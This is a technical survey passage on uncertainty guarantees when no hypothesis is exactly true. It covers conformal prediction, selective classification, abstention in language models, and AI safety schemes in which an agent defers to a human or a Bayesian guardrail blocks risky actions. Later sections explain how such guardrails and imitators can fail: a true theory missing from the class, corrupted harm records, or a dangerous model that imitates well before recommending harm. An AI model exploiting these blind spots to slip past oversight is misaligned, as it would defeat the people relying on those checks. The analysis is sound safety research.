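A similar argument works for rewards. Suppose each of N hypotheses specifies one action and a minimum reward for it, and at least one hypothesis is true. The learner takes the action with the highest minimum among the remaining hypotheses and deletes that hypothesis if the reward is lower. It never deletes a true hypothesis, so its reward falls below a true hypothesis's minimum at most N − 1 times. No hypothesis has to describe the other actions, but the learner has no guarantee of finding a better action that none of them specifies.

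*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends this approach to random outcomes. Each action has an unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary may pick any distribution from it. For certain classes that resemble linear bandits, Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret, measured against the best reward that the true credal sets guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a multi-step example in which a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and constrains only what follows from that action.

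Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, applies worst-case evaluation to agents that learn and plan. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each of its basic objects pairs a probability component with an offset, a constant added to the expected value, and so contains more than a credal set.

These guarantees still need a form of realizability, in that some partial description in the class must be correct. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis and notes that this standard is easier to meet than the best hypothesis in hindsight. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) calls its version of the assumption "credal realisability" and leaves the case without it to future work.

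A hypothesis that claims less is more likely to be true, but it also limits what the learner can guarantee. A designer could make the assumption certain to hold by adding the hypothesis that anything may happen. But that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward, and, like the hypothesis that always abstains in the work of Gangrade and colleagues, it would keep the surviving hypotheses from ever agreeing on an answer.

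### Honest uncertainty about the wrong line

The example with x² shows what most of these corrections leave out for learners that keep complete models. The table gives their 95% intervals at x = 10 after 100,000 examples with x between 0 and 1. The coarsened posterior uses α = 360, so its average tolerance equals the best line's KL divergence from the truth.

| Method | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|
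| Ordinary posterior | 9.8 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed power of 0.1 | 9.8 ± 0.6 |
| Width matched to sampling error | 9.8 ± 0.2 |
| BayesBag | 9.8 ± 0.3 |
| Coarsened posterior | 9.8 ± 3.4 |

The true value is 100. If a learner answers whenever its interval extends no more than 1 in either direction, it would abstain only with the coarsened posterior, and even that interval ends at about 13. Matching the width to sampling error changes almost nothing, because the ordinary posterior was already accurate about the best line. The ordinary posterior's width measures how precisely the data determine that line, not how far the line is from the curve.

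## Guarantees on average error that do not need a true hypothesis

A learner can find out how often it is wrong without a true hypothesis by checking its predictions against new labeled examples. It can then use the errors it finds to decide how cautious to be. For the line fitted to x², this check measures the gap between the line and the curve, which the width of the posterior didn't include. These guarantees assume nothing about H, but they apply to the average error over inputs, not to the error on each input, and they hold only while new inputs resemble those in the check.

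### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction:

1. Fit any model to the training examples.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits the model badly at input x. For numerical labels, a common choice is the distance between y and the model's prediction.
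3. Compute the scores of n further labeled examples, the calibration set.
4. Let the threshold q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where α is the permitted error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the model is x − 1/6, the best line for x² when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels have no noise. With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration examples, q is the 90th smallest distance between the line and the curve, typically about 0.12. The learner therefore predicts x − 1/6 ± 0.12.

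These intervals contain the true value with probability at least 90% if the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. With probability 90/100 it is among the lowest 90, so it is at most q and the interval contains the true value. More generally, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that the probability is b/(n + 1) if q is the b-th smallest of n calibration scores and there are no ties.

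No step of this proof refers to a true function or to H. A bad model only makes the sets larger. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), even purely random scores give valid sets, but these sets are random collections of labels and therefore useless.

The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and inputs. With 99 calibration examples, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets.

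### Abstaining when the set has several labels

A learner can turn these sets into an abstention rule by answering when the set contains exactly one label and outputting ⊥ otherwise. An answer is wrong only if the set missed the true label, so the learner answers wrongly on at most a fraction α of all inputs. The error rate among its answers can be higher than α. If α is 10% and the learner answers only 20% of inputs, up to half of its answers may be wrong.

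The result can be even worse. Take the earlier example, in which the true label is 1 only from 0.3 to 0.9 but the model uses a threshold rule that predicts 1 for every input from 0.3 upward. Suppose the model's stated confidence rises with distance from 0.3 along a logistic curve, and each label's score is 1 minus the model's probability for it. The highest 10% of true-label scores then all come from inputs above 0.9, where the model is confident and wrong.

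With α = 5% and a large calibration set, q falls in the middle of these scores. The prediction set is {0, 1} for every input up to about 0.95 and {1} above that. These sets contain the true label 95% of the time, as guaranteed. But the learner answers only on inputs above 0.95, and every answer is wrong.

### Bounding the error among answers

To control the error rate among answers, the learner has to measure it on the calibration examples it would have answered. Angelopoulos and Bates describe such a method for a fixed classifier with a confidence score. The learner goes through a list of confidence thresholds from strict to lenient. At each one, it counts how many calibration examples it would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. From these counts it computes an upper limit on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which that many errors or fewer would have probability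 at least δ. It stops the first time this limit exceeds the target and uses the previous threshold.

With δ = 5%, 10 errors in 1,000 answers give an upper limit of about 1.7%. If there are no errors, the limit falls to 5% after 59 answers and to 1% after 299.

Testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee if the list is fixed in advance. The learner can end up with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among answers is within the target.

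In the example with the confident errors above 0.9, the strictest thresholds have an error rate of 100%, so the first test fails and the learner abstains on every input. This is safe but useless, and it happens because the confidence score ranks the inputs badly.

Confidence scores from neural networks often rank inputs much better. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar method that finds the threshold by binary search. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error of 1%, δ = 0.1% and about 5,000 calibration images, it answered 79% of the test images with an error of 0.92%. On ImageNet, they could guarantee an error of 2% while answering almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

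### An average can hide a group

A method with a 95% success rate over all inputs can succeed on 100% of nine tenths of them and only 50% of the rest (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%). In the x² example, the conformal intervals contain the true value at every input between about 0.05 and 0.95 and at none outside that range. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

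A guarantee for each input would exclude this, but it is practically worthless without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose inputs come from a continuous range, so the learner almost never sees the same one twice. If the true labels change only in a tiny neighborhood of some input x, the training data will almost certainly contain no example from that neighborhood. The learner will therefore output the same set at x as it would have without the change, and the guarantee must still hold. So each possible label must be in the set at x with probability at least 1 − α. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that for real-valued labels the intervals must therefore have infinite expected length at almost every such input.

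The same argument applies to abstention. With two possible labels and α = 5%, the set must contain each label with probability at least 95%, so it contains both with probability at least 90%. A learner that answers only when the set has one label would abstain at least 90% of the time at almost every input, however much data it had.

Barber and colleagues also study the weaker requirement of 95% success within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A simple way to meet it is to demand 99.5% success overall, because even if the 0.5% of failures all fall in one tenth of the population, the failure rate there is only 5%. They prove that no distribution-free method can meet the requirement with intervals that are substantially shorter on average. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that other relaxed targets have also turned out to be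 difficult.

A user who knows in advance which groups matter can do better by computing a separate threshold for each group. At α = 5%, each group needs at least 19 calibration examples. With fewer, the position computed in step 4 is past the end of the list of scores, so the set has to include every label. Separate thresholds would help the patients under 25 if someone thought to make them a group, but not with a toxic dose range that nobody suspected.

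### When the inputs change

If new inputs come from a different distribution, exchangeability fails and the guarantee weakens. Angelopoulos and Bates show that if the new distribution differs from the calibration distribution by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the success rate falls by at most about 2ε. With ε = 5%, a 90% guarantee drops to about 80%. With ε = 50%, the bound gives no guarantee, and in practice nobody knows ε exactly. When the true function is x², the conformal interval at x = 10 is 9.83 ± 0.12, but the true value is 100.

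A learner whose predictions guide its own actions can cause such a shift by itself. Suppose an agent predicts the costs of 100 edges and picks the edge with the lowest predicted cost. Each true cost is 10, and each prediction is independently correct with probability 95% and is otherwise 1. At least one prediction is too low with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the agent almost always picks an edge whose predicted cost is wrong. The prediction for a randomly chosen edge would still be correct with probability 95%.

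The KWIK protocol was made for this setting, but it makes calibration harder. A KWIK learner that tried to estimate its error rate would have labels only for the inputs it was unsure about, which may be very different from the ones it answers.

### Paying a fixed price for each abstention

Guarantees on total loss can hold even when inputs are adversarial. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), the learner follows one of K experts in each round. Each expert combines a predictor with a rule for when to abstain. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and an abstention incurs a loss of c. The learner sees the true label only when it answers, which is the reverse of KWIK. For example, a voice assistant that asks a user to rephrase a question doesn't learn the right answer to the original question.

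For any sequence of inputs and labels, the algorithm of Cortes and colleagues has an expected total cost that exceeds the best expert's by at most

√(2(c² + 1)T ln K)

over T rounds. With 100 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.1, this is about 3,050, or 0.3% of a wrong answer per round.

If one of the experts always abstains, its total loss is 100,000, so the learner's expected loss is at most about 103,000, even if no expert is right. But the learner could meet this bound while giving 100,000 wrong answers.

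Cortes and colleagues also study inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, where the missing labels create a bias. If the learner abstains on hard inputs, it never sees how an expert that answers them would have done. It can judge that expert only on the easier inputs, so the expert looks better than it is. Cortes and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid this bias, and in their experiments it clearly outperformed an unbiased version of an existing method.

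The penalty for abstaining also affects how many labels a learner needs. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled from a large unlabeled pool. If a threshold rule is exactly right, binary search finds it to within error ε using about log(1/ε) labels. If no threshold is right, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε² labels to get within ε of the best threshold's error, even when the labels have no noise. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, show that on the order of log²(1/ε) labels are enough for threshold rules if each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the average of 0.5 for a random guess.

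The earlier example of two tied rules shows why it helps to count an abstention as slightly less than half an error. The rules disagree on 70% of inputs and are both right on the rest, and each has an error of 35%. If an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, a learner that abstains when the rules disagree has an average error of 0.49 × 70% = 34.3%, which is less than either rule's. It doesn't have to use labels to find out which rule is better. If an abstention counted as 0.5, the learner would only tie with the two rules.

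The bound on the number of labels contains a factor of 1/p², where p is how far the penalty for abstaining falls below 0.5. At a penalty of 0.49, this factor is 10,000, so the method saves labels only at high accuracy, when ε is well below 0.01.

The guarantee also covers only average loss, so a learner can meet it by copying the best hypothesis in H, including its mistakes. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy deliberately allow some wrong answers. They consider it too restrictive to require every answer to match the best hypothesis in H, especially on inputs where that hypothesis is wrong.

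### What agnostic methods lose when the class is right

A learner that doesn't rely on realizability can need many more queries than necessary when realizability holds. Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting*, prove this for learners that choose which of n inputs to query and receive noise-free labels. The table shows how the number of queries grows for certain function classes, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors.

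| Task | Agnostic learner | Learner that assumes realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best classifier in H | √n queries | log n queries |
| Keep regret low while looking for the best input | regret of \|H\| | regret of log \|H\| |
| Find the best input, with at most one label that H can't explain | n queries | a constant number of queries |

For a million inputs, √n is 1,000, while log₂ n is about 20.

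The last row is the most striking because the agnostic learner has to allow for only one exception. Suppose a catalog entry states which of 1,000 parts is the cheapest, and the entry is correct under every hypothesis. A learner that assumes realizability only has to read the entry. If one price may contradict the hypotheses, any part the learner hasn't checked could be cheaper than the one listed, so it has to check nearly all of them.

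These are worst cases, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that for threshold rules, agnostic algorithms can match the best rate possible under realizability. But where the gap exists, no algorithm can eliminate it. A learner has to gather the extra data before anyone can tell whether it was needed.

### Calibrated abstention in language models

These methods suit language models because nobody can plausibly claim that a model's hypothesis class contains the true answer to every question. Researchers treat the model as fixed and calibrate a confidence threshold on questions with known answers.

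How much a model must abstain depends first on how often it is wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple lower limit. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target error among answers is α, it has to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. This is the share it would need even if it abstained only on questions it would get wrong. On a set of factual questions called NQ Open, five small open-weight models were wrong on 80% of questions on average, so a 10% error target would force them to abstain on at least 78%. Better calibration cannot lower this limit, but a more accurate model can.

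Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The most successful method could certify a threshold in only 80 of them, and none of these 80 exceeded its target on test data. Uncertified rules of thumb missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

Even with suitable data, the error rate among answers can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, because each newly accepted answer may be right or wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control therefore does not apply directly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for general bounded losses, but with an extra error term of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

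Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found an exact counterexample to an earlier method, LEC. LEC picks the loosest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data, which favors thresholds that look acceptable by luck. In the counterexample, with 25 calibration examples and a target error rate of 20%, the true error rate is 20.8%.

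The corrected method uses separate data to certify a stricter threshold, then loosens it by a limited number of calibration examples. The table shows the results for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B with a target error of 20%.

| Question set | LEC: answered | LEC: wrong answers | Corrected: answered | Corrected: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
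| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

On two of the three sets, the correction pushes the error far below the target by making the model abstain on many questions it could have answered while still meeting the target. The guarantee assumes that all questions are drawn independently from one distribution, and it holds on average over calibration sets.

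The guarantee also covers only the overall error. On CommonsenseQA, loosening the certified threshold added about 10 answers per 100 questions, and 23% of the added answers were wrong. The overall error stayed within the target because the other answers were wrong much less often. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise criticizes selective conformal methods for controlling risk only on average over inputs.

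Calibration can fail badly when the questions change. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated a threshold on one data set and used it on another, with a target error of 10%. The error rate among answered questions exceeded the target in 14 tests. Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 tests, and the successful runs abstained on nearly every question.

A different method, which sees the true label after every question whether or not the model answers, met the target in all 16 tests by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. On data where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of questions. Kotte proves that feedback on answered questions alone is not enough for such a guarantee if the inputs can shift arbitrarily.

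*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) also works with partial feedback that an adversary may control. It treats choosing an abstention rule as a bandit problem and converts a regret bound into a bound on the error rate among answers. Like the bounds of Cortes and colleagues, this bound limits errors over a whole run, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

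## The assumption in AI safety proposals that rely on asking when unsure

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, want guarantees like KWIK's for highly capable AI systems. They reject conformal prediction because even a single error could be very harmful. Several proposals aim for such guarantees by having an AI system act alone only when its remaining hypotheses agree and ask a person otherwise. These proposals all need some form of realizability, but they differ in what the hypothesis class has to contain.

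### Noticing what the training data leave open

Taylor and colleagues use the name inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of recognizing when the training data don't determine an answer. They illustrate it with a story about an army neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would output ⊥ on the first bright picture of an American tank, and the label would then eliminate the brightness hypothesis.

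The guarantee requires that one of the learner's hypotheses give the right probability for every image. Suppose the Soviet tanks also happened to stand in front of trees, and the learner's only hypotheses were about brightness and trees. Both would label an American tank in a sunny forest as Soviet, so the learner would not ask. Taylor and colleagues call this realizability assumption strong and would like a learner that notices patterns none of its hypotheses can model. They point out that the agnostic KWIK framework of Szita and Szepesvári can require a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions, even for linear functions.

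*Reliable prediction* makes a slightly weaker assumption, that one of its 100 experts is "efficient relative to the learner". This roughly means that the learner can't predict that expert's errors. But an answer close to that expert's can still be wrong.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk about the same research agenda, says the true universe won't be in the class because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". It suggests a weaker condition called a grain of truth. Let Q be the learner's prior over ways of labeling the inputs, and let P be a better prior that the learner doesn't know. The condition is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every labeling f, so any outcome with probability q under Q has probability at most kq under P. If k is 1,000 and the learner keeps its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe below one in a million, the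 chance under P is below one in a thousand.

Early results were promising for some tasks, according to the talk. But the condition is still a form of realizability, because it holds only if Q is a mixture that gives P weight at least 1/k.

### Imitating a person where the likely models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that gradually takes over from a human demonstrator in a world that never resets. The learner has a prior over models of the demonstrator. At each step it does the following.

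1. It ranks the models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to it.
4. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act and updates the posterior on what the demonstrator does.

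Suppose three models have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The learner keeps the first two. If the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.6 under the second, and otherwise steers, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

The realizability assumption is that the demonstrator's exact policy, including any randomness in it, belongs to a countable class and has a prior weight w above zero. The learner needs no model of the rest of the world. If the assumption holds, then the true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof resembles the earlier argument about a coin whose true bias is one of the learner's models. When the data come from the true model, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior weight never rises, so the chance that its weight ever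 falls below α is at most α/w. As long as its weight is at least α, it passes the test in step 2.

As long as the true policy is among the kept models, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the learner asks less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner.

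In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurant features for a travel agency's clients, and the class contains 531,441 models of her. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and these questions involved about 4% of the client requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. With equal prior weights, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the learner to ask at every step.

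### When no model fits the demonstrator

The toy example includes the true model. Suppose instead that the demonstrator flips a fair coin to choose between left and right, while the learner starts with two equally weighted models that put the chance of a left turn at 20% and 80%. With α = 0.01, the learner asks with probability 0.6 while it keeps both models, and it drops one of them after 16 questions on average.

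After that, only one model is left, and its probabilities add up to 1, so the learner never asks again. It gets no more data about the demonstrator and turns left either 80% or 20% of the time forever. Lowering α to one in a million only delays this until the learner has asked about 100 questions.

Cohen and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of their results is that the model class must include the truth, which they call infeasible in many contexts. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the learner will plausibly also rarely cause them, but they don't prove this. The argument would require the best approximation to stay among the models the learner keeps, and Yang and Zhu's coin experiments show that a slightly better model can fall far behind by chance.

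### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a similar idea to an agent that seeks reward. The agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. If a human mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent may let the mentor act.

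Under the main safety theorem, if an event has never happened, the agent will with high probability not be the first to cause it, even if its designers can't describe it. The proof uses a "twin" of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change until then. If the agent keeps the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

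This requires the true world to be in a countable class of models. The class must also contain the twin, so some program within the agent's computational limits must be able to determine from the history and the next action whether the event happens. Rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and the results about the agent's performance and how often it asks require the mentor's policy to be in a separate class of policies.

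Under the theorem, the probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true world's prior weight and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to cover 99.999999999% of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter reply that if the agent watches the mentor for a period before it starts to act, the true world's weight could become much larger.

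### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to a guardrail that checks another system's actions. The paper compares this approach to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. If one member is right, though we don't know which, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The guardrail blocks an action if this prediction exceeds a threshold.

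In practice, the theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use the same rule as the imitator to decide which ones to keep. If the true theory has prior weight w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest prediction among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm for any action, even if the distribution of the data changes. For w = 1/1,000 and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005.

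The paper states that its bounds depend on the true theory having nonzero prior weight. Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* illustrates why with a robot that can go through one of two doors. Under one theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. The robot should go right, because that is safe under both theories. But if going right kills people and neither theory predicts this, a guardrail that considers only these two theories will approve going right.

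Bengio and colleagues note that when the model class doesn't contain the true theory, the posterior can still converge to the KL projection if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This doesn't bound the harm, because the projection can be very wrong about an action that is rare in the data.

Corrupted data can also rule out the true theory. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are correct. If the recording process fails, the theory about records fits better.

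*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee is circular in practice. Checking that some theory describes the world well enough to predict harm would require solving much of the safety problem that the guardrail was meant to solve. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it means the theorem can't by itself justify trusting a guardrail in an open-ended setting.

Bengio and colleagues list the requirement for a single complete and correct theory as an open problem. They hope bounds based on partial explanations could avoid this requirement, which is also the aim of the partial hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism. In his talk, Bengio proposes that a system that can't cover every theory should at least include every theory humans have written down. The system would then avoid any action that one of these theories identifies as extremely dangerous, but it could still take an action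 whose danger no human had foreseen.

### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has ten known binary features, and its average reward depends on a hidden vector of ten bits. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the actions with the highest average reward are often the most dangerous.

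One guardrail relied on a theorem that assumes independent data from a fixed distribution. The agent's choices kept changing the distribution, but the guardrail was still very cautious, at least in this problem. But the experiment doesn't test realizability, because the learner considers all 1,024 possible vectors, including the true one.

The guardrail that allows the data distribution to change rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With equal weights on 1,024 vectors, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, which is toward the cautious end.

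At large values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But it usually underestimated the risk when an action really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Most of its overestimates were for safer actions, so the good overall rate hid the most serious errors.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference, partly because that needs a prior containing the true world model or an approximation of it. The paper's agent never has to model the world. In each round it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The goal is to keep the product of these probabilities over all rounds almost as high as the mentor's.

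Instead of using a world model, they assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In situation x, the chances of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's action for x and with the mentor's action for x′ differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decides which action is safe in each one. In the middle of a section, the wrong action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and this chance falls to zero at the edges. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 errors, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance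 of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run if the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero.

The positive result adds a form of realizability, requiring that the mentor's policy belong to a class that the agent knows and that has finite dimension. One version uses the VC dimension and requires that the inputs not be too concentrated. The other allows adversarial inputs but uses the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for online learning. The agent gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor. It sometimes asks at random, and it also asks when it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input. Both its extra risk and the share of rounds in which it asks then go to zero as the number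 of rounds grows.

Progress can be slow if the inputs have many dimensions. The table shows how the bounds scale for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor for the size of the policy class.

| Dimensions of the input | Extra risk of catastrophe | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

If the mentor's policy is outside the class, the agent still acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action on a similar input, so the similarity assumption still limits the risk from each mistake. But the agent may make mistakes in a constant share of rounds. With one-dimensional inputs, L = 1 and a million rounds, each mistake adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds, 10,000 such mistakes could reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe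 to about 37%.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their environment. Under standard online learning assumptions, its algorithm's total loss and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### Would a class of all programs be enough?

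A natural response to these problems is to make the class so large that it must contain the truth. There are only countably many computer programs, so a prior can give each one a positive weight, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Cohen and Hutter say that one such class, the semicomputable world models, is large enough to make their assumption "innocuous". When an audience member asked how to avoid a prior that excludes the right answer, Bengio gave the example of a space of programs with no size limit. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior".

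This argument is strong for learners that weight their hypotheses, because they can have infinitely many and still keep their guarantees as long as the true one has some weight. But that weight can be very small, which raises the bound on the number of questions. For the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, α has to be well below the true model's weight w, so the bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴. One extra bit in the shortest program for the demonstrator multiplies the bound by 16, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a trillion.

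This is an upper limit, and the restaurant example shows that actual numbers can be much lower. Cohen and colleagues point out that a period of pure observation can quickly raise the true model's weight if most other models make clearly different predictions. But if each wrong model differs from the truth at only one step, and that step is different for each model, observation helps very little.

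A universal class is worse for the other learners. The enumeration algorithm may ask as many as |H| − 1 questions, which sets no limit if H is infinite. The bounds of Plaut and colleagues grow in proportion to the dimension of the policy class. A class that contains every policy has infinite dimension, so their impossibility result applies.

A broad model class can also make a guardrail block too much. As Bengio and colleagues note, some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Only trying such an action could refute the theory, and the guardrail prevents that.

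### Worlds that contain the learner

Demski and Garrabrant raise a more basic objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is that a learner is part of the world it is trying to predict. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a hypothesis as detailed as the world itself. The hypothesis might be short, since a short program might generate a very complicated world, but to use it the learner would have to compute what the whole world does, including what the learner itself does.

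The class of all programs doesn't avoid this problem, because no computer can run the ideal agent that compares all of them. A real agent has to use a smaller class, such as programs that run within a time limit. Comparing these programs takes longer than running any one of them, so in general none of them can reproduce the agent's own behavior. If that behavior affects the world, the true world is outside the class.

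Defenders of the imitation approach reply that the learner only has to model a person. A good model can leave out the computer running the learner, because that computer isn't one of the main causes of how the person drives or writes. This makes realizability more plausible for imitation than for an agent that models its entire environment, which includes the computer.

But the computer's request for help does affect how the person acts. A driver who has to take over suddenly may crash in a situation that an attentive driver would have handled. The system could warn the driver a few seconds ahead, though this would cause some false alarms. The theorems handle part of this problem. The limit on the imitator's questions holds even if the demonstrator's behavior depends on when the imitator asks, as long as some model in the class describes that dependence. The theorem that unlikely events stay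 unlikely assumes no such dependence.

### Rankings that never settle

Without a true model in the class, the learner also has no guarantee that a good model will stay near the top of the ranking. Suppose one model of a doctor better predicts her decisions about children, and another better predicts her decisions about elderly patients. A long series of elderly patients could push the first model out of the kept set just before a difficult case involving a child. If the class contains a true model, the learner can limit the chance of ever dropping it. When every model is wrong, the ranking can keep changing forever, and no fixed cutoff is sure to keep the model that the learner will need next.

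This matters most if some models are dangerous as well as inaccurate. A model might imitate the doctor well for a long time and then recommend something harmful. The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, so it won't follow the harmful recommendation as long as an accurate and harmless model is kept. If all the harmless models drop out through bad luck, the remaining ones could all assign the harmful action a high probability, and the learner wouldn't ask.

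One reply from defenders is that gaps in knowledge should affect harmless and dangerous models alike. For every dangerous model that correctly predicts how the doctor treats the elderly, a broad class should contain a harmless one that does the same, so the relative weight of the two kinds is what matters. This seems reasonable for a learner that searches the whole class, but a practical learner generates only some of the possible models and may miss the harmless counterpart.

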